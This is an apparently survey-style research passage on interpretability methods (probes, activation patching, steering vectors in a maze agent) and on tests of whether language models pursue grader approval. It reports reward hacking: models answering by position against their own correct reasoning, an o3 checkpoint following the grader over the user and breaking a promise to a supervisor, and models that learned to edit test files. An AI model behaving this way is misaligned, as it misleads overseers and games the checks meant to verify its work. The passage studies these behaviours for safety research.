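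Other figures in the study weaken this evidence. About 87% of the moves fitted the real grid, a higher share than fitted the decoded map. A map of what the model believes should predict its moves at least as well as the real grid does. Conversely, of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right on the real grid, depending on its size. In those cases, the error seems to have been in the probe rather than the model.

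Some of the 57.9% must also be due to chance. In grids with few walls, where two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, up to 88.4% of mistakes fitted the decoded map. In the densest mazes, where only one route leads to the goal, 37.4% did. Comparing the moves with maps decoded from other grids would show how many matches to expect by chance.

The researchers attribute the poorer fit to using only a single best guess for each position. When they allowed for the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions of the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But each extra position makes more moves count as optimal, so the fit would have improved to some extent whatever positions the model represented. The decoded maps suggest that misperception causes some of the mistakes, but they don't show how many.

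The probe results also don't help explain why the model pursues keys. The probe had no category for a key, and the researchers trained it on grids where the goal was the only target. It can show that the model's activations encode the goal's location, but not whether a key plays a similar role in the model. To find out, the researchers would need to probe the model on grids with useless keys, where reaching the key and reaching the goal require different moves.

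#### Decoding a plan

The researchers also trained probes to predict the model's next ten moves. Each probe predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't use its earlier predictions to guess the later moves. They trained the probes on 3,000 runs and tested them on 300.

The best probe predicted the next move correctly in 41.5% of runs using activations from before reasoning, compared with 25% for a random guess among four moves. After reasoning, its accuracy rose to 66.49%. But the probe was worse at predicting longer plans after reasoning. Using the earlier activations, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of runs, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The map probe's accuracy also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%. The researchers interpret these results to mean that reasoning shifts the activations from a broad picture of the grid towards the choice of the next move.

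Probes of three sizes were compared to check that the probes weren't solving the grids themselves. If they had been, the largest should have done best, but the middle-sized one did better on activations recorded after reasoning. This is some evidence that they weren't, though the largest may have done worse because 3,000 examples were too few to train it well.

A probe can also miss a lot. By the end of its reasoning, the model usually gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, yet the probe was right in only 66.49% of runs. Even a perfectly decoded plan wouldn't identify the goal if two rival goals led to the same moves.

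#### Information that can be read but not used to steer

Finally, the researchers tried activation patching, copying some of the model's activations from its run on one grid into its run on another. They paired 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves, and kept only pairs in which the model moved correctly on both.

Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the layers and text positions where the probes had read the map. Copying all the layers at once did change the move when done at the grid's symbols or just before the answer. In 144 control runs where the same move was right for both grids, copying left the move unchanged, so the procedure wasn't just disrupting the model.

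The researchers conclude that the information behind each move is spread across layers. Changing one layer may have no effect because the others still carry the original grid. Copying every layer replaces so much of the computation that it can't show which part mattered. The single-layer result therefore doesn't prove that the model makes no use of the information the probes read, but it does show that a probe can read information accurately at a layer without that information influencing the agent's moves from there. A probe can establish that information about a goal is present in the activations, which makes it less likely that an agent missed its target because it lacked that information. Researchers have to change the activations to learn whether the information directs the agent's moves.

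## Changing the activations to see whether behaviour follows

Mini and colleagues changed the activations in the 11 cheese-tracking channels, but not the picture of the maze, to test whether the mouse acts on the information in those channels.

### Patching in activations from another maze

In the maze, activation patching takes three steps:

1. Run the network on a second maze and save the activations of the 11 channels.
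2. Run it on the original maze, and overwrite the 11 channels with the saved values when the computation reaches their layer.
3. Let the later layers finish as usual, and compare the move probabilities with the normal ones.

If the channels encode only the cheese's position, patching in their activations from a second maze should have the same effect whatever that maze's walls look like. The mouse's moves should stay the same if the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese is elsewhere in the second maze, the mouse should act as if the cheese were at that position in its own maze.

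Across 200 mazes, the patch changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. These channels clearly affect the mouse's move, largely through the cheese's position. They also seem to carry other information about the maze, since the move sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place. In contrast, patching single layers of GPT-OSS-20B never changed its move.

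Even a perfect set of channels wouldn't score 100%, because the new position sometimes requires the same move as the old one and this mouse sometimes ignores cheese. The count also includes any change of move, even if the mouse didn't turn towards the new position. In the published examples, the mouse went to the new position when that position was close to the training region. When the new position was in the bottom right, the mouse usually headed for the top right.

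As a control, the researchers patched 11 other channels chosen at random. They measured the average change in move probabilities over all open squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels, as the hypothesis predicts. But patching these channels had about 70% of its full effect even when the cheese hadn't moved. Mini and colleagues had expected a clearer result, and suspect they picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's moves. They also point out that the average can't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at the squares that matter. The count at decision squares avoids this problem, but it has no random-channel control.

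### Setting activations by hand

Researchers can also set activations to values they choose. The team set one of channel 55's activations to +5.5, leaving the other 32,767 in the layer unchanged, and the mouse often headed for the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. They had picked +5.5 by trying a range of values on a single maze. Setting the whole channel to zero had much less effect. It reliably but only slightly weakened cheese-seeking in dozens of mazes, and the team noticed no other change. Since one channel can redirect the mouse but zeroing it changes little, other parts of the network probably serve the same function.

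To measure how well an edit steers the mouse to a particular square, Mini and colleagues took the shortest path to that square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of its steps. If the path visits squares $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n$ by moves $a_0, \ldots, a_{n-1}$, the score of policy $\pi$ is

$$P_{\text{path}}(s_n\mid\pi)=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}.$$

Taking the $n$-th root keeps long paths from scoring low just because they have many steps, but it also means a path can score high even if the mouse rarely follows it to the end. Suppose a path has 20 steps, and the mouse takes 19 of them with probability 0.99 but chooses the correct branch at the only fork with probability 0.05. The mouse completes the path in about 4% of runs, yet the score is 0.85. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing edits than for judging whether any one of them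 succeeds.

For the comparison, the researchers removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, using a smaller value of +1.0 in each. On a 20-step path where every step had the average probability, editing all 11 channels would make direct arrival about four times as likely as editing only channel 55.

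Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they didn't find. This is plausible, but the edit may also fall short because a single high activation is a poor imitation of the pattern that real cheese produces, even if the 11 channels are the only ones tracking cheese. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach, although editing still raised the average score at every distance.

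The edits rule out the explanation that the mouse tracked the cheese in order to avoid it, since such a mouse would have moved away from the edited spot. The channels' activations alone could not rule this out.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

A *steering vector* is a difference between two sets of activations that researchers add or subtract to push behaviour one way. Let $A(m,c,s)$ be all 32,768 activations at the chosen layer when the maze is $m$, the cheese is at $c$ and the mouse is on square $s$. If $s_0$ is the starting square and $\varnothing$ means no cheese, the *cheese vector* is

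$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(m,c,s_0)-A(m,\varnothing,s_0).$$

The researchers then replaced the activations on every square with $A(m,c,s)+\alpha\,v_{\text{cheese}}$, where $\alpha=1$ adds the vector and $\alpha=-1$ subtracts it. On the starting square, subtraction gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese, so the result there is trivial. On the other squares, the algebra does not guarantee that the same vector will work.

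In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding the vector did not change it. To check that the subtraction wasn't just disrupting the network, Mini and colleagues added random numbers of similar size instead. This made the mouse's moves somewhat incoherent, whereas the mouse could still find its way to the top right after they subtracted the cheese vector.

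Grietzer suggested that the vector changes whether the network detects cheese at one place in the picture. If so, adding the vector would do nothing because the network already detects the cheese, and a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place. The team found that it worked when the two cheese positions were up to about two squares apart. Subtracting the vector also often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. In a few mazes the behaviour differed, so the explanation is incomplete.

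If Grietzer is mostly right, subtracting the vector shows little about what the mouse values, because a cheese-seeking mouse that can't detect the cheese will also walk past it. A commenter on the forum post noted that the same subtraction on the image's pixels would erase the cheese, and expected the early layers to behave similarly. The commenter proposed trying the subtraction at each layer, since the layer where it stopped working might be where the network starts to plan its moves.

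Alex Turner, who supervised the project, later found a vector for the corner. He compared a maze $m$ with an edited copy $m'$ in which the mouse could get to a higher square at the top right:

$$v_{\text{corner}} = A(m',s_0)-A(m,s_0).$$

The paper's main text gives this subtraction in the opposite order, but its appendix gives the order shown here, which fits the reported effect. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. In one maze, the unmodified mouse stopped short of the corner, but it went all the way when the vector was added. Mini and colleagues were surprised that subtracting the vector didn't make the mouse less likely to go there. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

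Subtracting a vector tests whether the mouse's ordinary behaviour depends on what the vector represents, while adding it tests whether strengthening that representation is enough to change the behaviour. The cheese vector passed the subtraction test, and the edits to channel 55 showed that a false cheese signal can attract the mouse. The top-right vector passed only the addition test, and it may work by making the network represent an open route to the far corner, which is information about the maze rather than a goal.

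Mini and colleagues claim to have found circuits for only one of the mouse's goals, reaching the cheese. They located part of the network's representation of this intended goal, but their only internal evidence for the proxy, reaching the top-right corner, is a single steering vector. This makes the mouse's failure hard to explain, because the proxy is what sends it to the wrong place. The network may have no separate signal for the corner. A network that moved up and right by default, unless cheese was close enough to attract it, would behave in much the same way.

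### Tracing the failure to particular channels

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a forum post from July 2023, looked for the parts of the same network that send the mouse to the corner. It compared two mazes that differed by one wall, which determined whether the path to the cheese led up or right. Activations that were the same in both mazes could not be involved in that choice. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer differed a lot between the two. In rotated versions of the mazes, its activations added up to more than 35 when the path to the cheese led up and to less than 11 otherwise.

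The author then collected 2,000 random mazes in which the mouse stood on the decision square and channel 121's activations added up to more than 30. The cheese was inside the training region in 1,000 of these mazes and outside it in the other 1,000.

| Position of the cheese | Path to the cheese led up | Mouse's likeliest move was up |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training region | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Outside the training region | 39.1% | 95.1% |

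Inside the training region, a high value in this channel almost always meant the cheese was up. Outside it, the upward path usually led to the corner instead of the cheese, but the mouse still took it. The author suggests that the final layers treat the channel as a "go up" signal in both cases. Another channel showed nearly the same pattern for "go right".

To test whether the channel causes the upward moves, the author set it to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese rose from 40% to 52%. In 15.7% of the mazes, the edited network succeeded where the original had failed, and in 3.5% it failed where the original had succeeded. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this difference.

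This is good evidence that channel 121 pushes the mouse upwards, but much weaker evidence that the misgeneralization is located there. The mouse starts in the bottom left, so when the cheese is in the bottom right, weakening any upward push should help the mouse reach it, whatever the cause of the push. Also running the test with the cheese in the top left would be more informative, because losing a useful direction signal should then make the mouse less likely to reach the cheese. Channel 121 is also close to the network's output, so it may only reflect a choice already computed in earlier layers. The author acknowledges that the next question is why such channels activate for the path to the corner.

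The post gives two further caveats. Decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region, and the experiment didn't control for this difference. Setting 16 important channels to zero at once changed the mouse's behaviour a lot, but in the maze shown the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. Some of those channels are never normally close to zero. One ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero puts the network in a state that no ordinary maze produces.

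### Activations that never occur naturally

Many interventions produce activations outside the model's natural distribution. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined three common techniques and found that all of them did this. Patching can do it even when every value it uses is natural. Suppose the natural states of two activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but patching the second value of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

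Patching 11 of the mouse's 128 channels could have a similar effect. Those 11 then correspond to a new cheese position, while any other channels that track the cheese still correspond to the old one.

Grant and colleagues call such a departure *harmless* if the later layers' output doesn't depend on it, and *pernicious* if it activates computations that the network doesn't normally use. They stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being tested. Seeing the mouse go to the target location is enough to show that editing one activation can redirect it, but not that the mouse ordinarily finds cheese by using channel 55, because the edit might have drawn it to the target in some other way.

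As one check for the maze, a researcher can patch the whole layer from a copy of the maze in which only the cheese has moved. The network has no memory, and everything it computes passes through this layer, so the patch must have exactly the same effect as moving the cheese. The researcher can then patch only the 11 channels from that copy, then only the other 117. If the 11 channels reproduce nearly all of the effect, the hand-made edits fell short because they were crude. If the other 117 have a large effect by themselves, Mini and colleagues are right that they missed some circuits.

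### Right answers through an unused path

An intervention can produce exactly the expected behaviour through a path that the network never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for patches along a single direction, which mix several activations instead of replacing them one by one. Their toy network copies a number $x$ using three hidden units with values $x$, 0 and $x$. Its output is

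$$0\times\text{unit 1}+2\times\text{unit 2}+1\times\text{unit 3}.$$

Only unit 3 contributes to the output, because the output doesn't depend on unit 1 and unit 2 is zero for every input. If we run the network on the number 1, the units are (1, 0, 1). We then patch in the activations for the number 5, which are (5, 0, 5), along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two states differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is $2\times2+1=5$.

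The output is correct for the number 5, but unit 3 still holds a 1. The patch worked because unit 1 differs between the two inputs and unit 2 can affect the output, although neither normally carries the number to the output. Makelov and colleagues report a similar case in the language model GPT-2. One direction in a layer seemed to encode the order of two names in a sentence, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed very little to the task.

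In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues had tested directions by removing the component that the next set of weights ignores and checking whether the effect survived. When Wu and colleagues applied this test to unit 3, which does carry the number, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject the correct explanation. They also found the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the disputed patches produced the expected name in at most 4.2% of cases.

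The reply shows that this test can't reliably separate real paths from unused ones. The arithmetic of the toy example still holds, since the patch gives the right answer without changing the unit that normally carries the number. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in trained networks.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden paths in four language models. The paths were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved normally, but some interventions activated them. Switching the paths off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

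An intervention can produce activations that look natural without working by the normal route. On a task with gendered pronouns, distance to the nearest natural example scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at detecting successes that relied on hidden paths, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others.

A better method is to check the later layers. Liu and Chen recorded the range of values each later neuron took in natural runs that gave the same answer, then repeated the intervention with every neuron held within its range and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden path pushed individual neurons out of range. When only the combination of values was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models, so passing the check doesn't rule out a hidden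 path.

At most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity in the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, but about 30% did on one grammar task in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen found the Qwen successes with a search that deliberately avoided the directions that normally carry the information, so the 30% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary patching. An equivalent check for the mouse would be to record the later activations when real cheese attracts it to a square, hold the edited run within those ranges, and see whether the mouse still goes there.

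A search for the most effective edit can also find one that has a larger effect than replacing the network's whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares learned patches, which replace only part of the state, with patches that replace all of it. When a small language model classified film reviews, patching one learned direction in its final state moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state did. Training had rewarded the direction for having a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the patches to match a target effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend using the effect of the whole state as the reference.

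The maze edits show no such excess. Moving the cheese worked better than any of them, even though the researchers had tuned the size of the edits for the largest effect. But this comparison can't detect every unused path. In the toy network, for example, the misleading patch had exactly the same effect as replacing the whole state.

### Steering that works only on average

The average effect of a steering vector can also hide failures on individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which the effect of steering varied widely between inputs and was the opposite of what was intended for a significant share of them. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to produce the vectors. All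 seven worked on average, but their effects were highly variable and often pushed individual answers the wrong way.

A steering vector is usually the average of many differences between pairs of activations. Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions, and they conclude that it is unreliable when the model has no coherent direction for the behaviour. A researcher can measure this agreement before steering to help predict whether it will be reliable. The researcher should then report the effect on each input, using inputs that played no part in making the vector, and compare it with the effect of random vectors of the same size. These precautions also apply to steering a language model against a representation of its grader.

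Failed steering is also hard to interpret. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that in the most common type of failure, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the task, the prompt's activations pointed away from the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model didn't encode the concept for that prompt. Another 10% to 27% of failures occurred where the network was so sensitive to small changes that steering had almost no consistent effect. When subtracting the top-right vector failed to weaken the mouse's corner-seeking, the cause may likewise have been the vector or where the researchers applied it, so the failure is only weak evidence about whether the network represents the corner as a goal.

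## Testing whether a language model pursues its grader's approval

### A proxy that is easy to move

A language model can learn a proxy as simple as a maze agent's goal of reaching the corner. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the right answer was always option A. The intended goal was to solve the problem, but the proxy, choosing A, also earned full reward on every training question.

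The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Another model wrote three wrong options for each question, based on common mistakes, to make 1,266 multiple-choice training questions. As a control, the researchers trained copies of the same models on the same questions with the right answers shuffled among the four positions. The reward depended on the chosen option and the format of the answer, but did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. The decorrelation test used 135 new questions with the right answers in random positions.

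The experiment used ten models from three families, and many of the smaller ones learned the proxy. Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% of the test questions right after shuffled training but only 26% after biased training, when it chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and its rate of choosing A rose from 26% to 94%. Always picking A gets about a quarter of these questions right. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems after the same biased training.

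Several of the models still did the arithmetic correctly in their written reasoning, which suggests that their low accuracy was not simply a capability failure. On a question about how much more juice box C costs than juice box B, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out 11 − 9 = 2, which was option D, and then answered A. Mishra and colleagues counted such cases in two ways. A program checked whether the last number in the reasoning was the right answer, and a second language model judged whether the reasoning supported the right answer. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the reasoning was right but the chosen option was wrong.

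| Model | Number check, shuffled training | Number check, biased training | Model judge, shuffled training | Model judge, biased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 | 28.6 | 11.4 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 | 19.3 | 5.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.4 |

The two measures differ widely for Qwen2.5-3B, so the true rate is uncertain, but both rose sharply in the first three models. Even a perfect reasoner that always chose A couldn't score much above 75%, because A would be correct by chance on the other questions.

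The training schedule may partly explain why the models' answers contradicted their reasoning. The models first practised giving only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed by a letter. They could have learned to choose A before their reasoning could affect the choice. The control models followed the same schedule and contradicted their reasoning much less often, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, someone who judged these models' goal from their reasoning would have got it wrong.

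The habit of choosing by position also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A an average of 27% of the time after shuffled training and 77% after biased training. Asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, the biased model chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A, but never when it was option B. This shows that the model was following the position rather than the content, though this was a single prompt and most of the other models hardly reacted to it.

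Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. Some went back to solving the maths problems. But two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions, so a test on maths alone can make the bias look more fully removed than it is.

### Why the grader's approval is harder to separate

Shuffling the answers works because the reward stays with the right answer while the position changes. But the grader's approval always goes together with the reward. Similarly, moving the cheese couldn't distinguish a mouse that pursued cheese from one that pursued "whatever earns reward", because both would go to the cheese wherever it was.

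For the same reason, training on more environments may not remove the proxy. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it, because an agent that ran past the coin now lost reward. But each new task for a language model comes with a grader, and a model that satisfies every grader loses no reward. Approval and the designers' wishes differ only on tasks where the grader makes mistakes, and on those tasks a model that pursues approval gets more reward.

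More varied training might even encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* proposes this hypothesis based on a toy mathematical model that compares reasoning about reward with behaviours that score well without such reasoning.

Suppose training rewards 10,000 attempts, spread evenly across environments. With 10 environments, it can reinforce a trick that works in only one of them up to 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, it can reinforce that trick at most 10 times. In both cases, it can reinforce a strategy that works everywhere up to 10,000 times.

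In the toy model, reasoning about reward can be very rare before training and still dominate afterwards if the training is diverse enough. On a log-log plot of starting probability against training diversity, the threshold for reward-seeking to dominate is roughly a straight line. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability therefore multiplies the diversity needed by a roughly constant factor.

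A general strategy might beat a collection of narrow tricks for these reasons, but reward-seeking isn't the only general strategy. Doing what the user or developer intends also works in every environment where the grader is accurate. Training in varied environments therefore doesn't by itself favour seeking approval over pursuing the intended goal. The outcome may depend on how often graders are wrong and which strategy the model finds more easily. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test arguments like these.

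To tell whether a model is pursuing its grader's approval or serving the user, a tester could try stating in the prompt that the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), the user asked for an odd number, while a block of metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A copy of OpenAI's o3 saved late in training explicitly disregarded the user and satisfied the grader.

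But a model may recognize such a prompt as a test. In another transcript, a model followed the users, as intended, but reasoned that it should do so because graders would reward it. A third model took the stated grader preference for a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. Because a model can follow users to get reward, choosing the users' preference in such a test is weak evidence against reward-seeking. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so the transcripts don't show how often models reason this way.

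### Changing beliefs without a prompt

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader before the test began. They treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree and exclude models that score well without representing their grader. The term covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that wants approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, so the test can't distinguish between them.

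Their method is *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model further on invented documents that treat some claim as true. It has four steps:

1. The researchers write a description of a world in which the claim holds, for example one where OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores for a certain style.
2. A language model extracts individual facts from the description.
3. It expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
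4. The researchers train the model under test to predict the text of these documents.

The documents describe what someone rewards or prefers and never how AI models respond. Otherwise, the model might simply imitate the behaviour in them.

The first experiments used three Python style choices with no right answer. A program can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a longer loop, put text in single or double quotes, and catch errors or stop when one occurs. Neither option in each pair solves the task better, so task performance can't explain why a model would change its style to suit the grader.

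An early version of the test, which gave the model documents about one party at a time, failed. The researchers tried it on a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading documents in which a fictional EU law required comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. The researchers call this *belief transfer*. Belief transfer would also affect a well-meaning model, which could reasonably infer that users want comprehensions if the grader rewards them.

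The researchers solved this by giving the grader and users conflicting preferences. One copy of the model learned from documents that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The researchers matched the two sets of documents in number, length and tone, then gave both copies the same coding tasks, with prompts that mentioned neither preference.

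### What the log-odds gap measures

Let $p$ be how often the model uses a feature $f$, such as comprehensions, after learning that the grader prefers it and the other party prefers the alternative. Let $q$ be how often the mirrored copy, which has learned the reverse, uses the same feature. The gap is the difference between the two copies' log-odds:

$$\Delta_f=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

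Suppose a model writes comprehensions in 80% of tasks when it believes the grader prefers them, and in 30% when it believes the grader prefers loops. Then

$$\Delta_f=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx1.39-(-0.85)=2.23.$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the other party. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move. A rise from 90% to 99% counts as 2.4, while one from 50% to 59% counts as 0.36. Højmark and colleagues in effect add one imaginary run with the feature and one without it to avoid infinite values.

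A simple model helps to interpret the result. Let $b$ be the log-odds of using $f$ without any relevant beliefs. Suppose that a belief about the grader shifts these log-odds by $g$ towards the grader's preference, and a belief about the other party shifts them by $d$ towards that party's preference. The two copies then have log-odds of $b+g-d$ and $b-g+d$, so

$$\Delta_f=2(g-d).$$

The model's ordinary coding preferences, $b$, cancel out. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both parties or gives them equal weight. If the gap grows during training, the grader may have gained influence or the other party may have lost it.

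### Testing the test on models with known goals

Nobody knows in advance which party an ordinary model favours, so Højmark and colleagues first built three models with known targets. They started from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and trained one copy to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each target, they instructed the model to serve it, kept the runs where the model did so, rewrote the reasoning to remove references to the instructions, and trained the copy on the result.

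On short Python tasks, the average gap favoured the right target for all three models. Swapping the grader's and the user's preferred styles changed the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions by 81 percentage points. The grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models also passed on three other sets of coding tasks.

The exception was the user-pleasing model, which sided slightly with the grader on those three sets when the grader and the user disagreed. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and other checks showed that the user-pleasing model had learned its target least well. Even so, its gaps had moved towards the user compared with the original model's.

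This explanation is plausible. But if a model trained to please users can get a slightly pro-grader score, a small positive gap is not enough to call an unfamiliar model a reward-seeker. Comparing a model before and after some training is safer, because any bias in the documents that affects both versions equally cancels out.

### Results on o3 and on models that cheat

Højmark and colleagues made that comparison with four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 behaves. They tested each checkpoint with all six pairs of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. Each pair was tested with three coding features and two mirrored versions, which required 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint.

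Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader over each of the other three parties grew during training, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. A general improvement in absorbing documents is a poor explanation, because it should have affected those gaps too. The other three parties might all have lost influence together, but one of them, the EU law, was a control that should have had little influence to lose. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about broken promises. It was smaller on two other sets, where it was uncertain or slightly negative for some pairs.

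The promise task also tested honesty. The model needed a tool to finish its coding assignment, but to get access it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leadership that demands honesty, and the mirrored set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise and the log-odds gaps calculated from these rates.

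| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in points | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so they didn't make it dishonest. The belief that its grader rewards honesty led it to keep its promise, even though it had also learned that the leadership preferred a finished task. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent in general.

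In a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the difference was again small early in training and large late in training. The result is therefore less likely to depend on something peculiar to the promise task.

The written reasoning gives mixed support for the explanation. In one transcript, the late checkpoint reasoned that its work is usually graded on whether tests pass and broke its promise, even though it had recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. In another, it recalled that the grader liked single quotes but not that leadership preferred double quotes. A model that recalls only the grader's preference might assume that everyone shares it, which is belief transfer again. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations for the growing gap, including better absorption of the documents and longer reasoning, and concluded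 that none adequately explains it.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks scored by automatic tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average swing towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the swing rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently reported that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster than Kimi did. Kimi isn't an OpenAI model, so documents about OpenAI's grader may fit it less well.

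The documents didn't mention editing test files. If gpt-oss-120b had learned only to edit test files, there would be no reason to expect it to give more weight to the grader's preferences about loops. The result suggests that training on one kind of cheating taught it a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the main finding did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This training may not make every model more reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor setup. To tell these explanations apart, a tester could first train a version of Olmo to please its grader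 and check that the method detects it.

### How far the belief test can be trusted

The o3 evidence comes from one training run of one model family. Most of the tasks were short and simple, unlike the long projects where reward-seeking would do the most harm. The model may also fail to recall the implanted beliefs in complicated tasks, even if it states them correctly when asked directly, so a small gap in those tasks could reflect a failure of recall.

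Training on the documents creates a new model, but the conclusions are about the original. Højmark and colleagues assume that the training changes only the intended beliefs, but they didn't compare the two models broadly on unrelated tasks. Each reported rate also comes from a single training run. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates varied by only 4 points. However, any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent runs could vary more.

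Even if a model favours the grader over users and leadership, it might give more weight to something the test doesn't compare, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. A more capable model might also notice that someone had implanted its beliefs and hide its preferences. The researchers searched their transcripts for signs that models doubted these beliefs and found no clear instances, but a model could have had doubts that it left out of its written reasoning.

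### Grader awareness in the activations

Models can reason about a grader with or without mentioning it, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes both. Early in training, the model sometimes speculated in its written reasoning about a grader that nobody had mentioned. When asked to write a social media post for a shop, for example, it listed what "the grader probably checks". Anthropic saw no clear instances of this written speculation in the final model.

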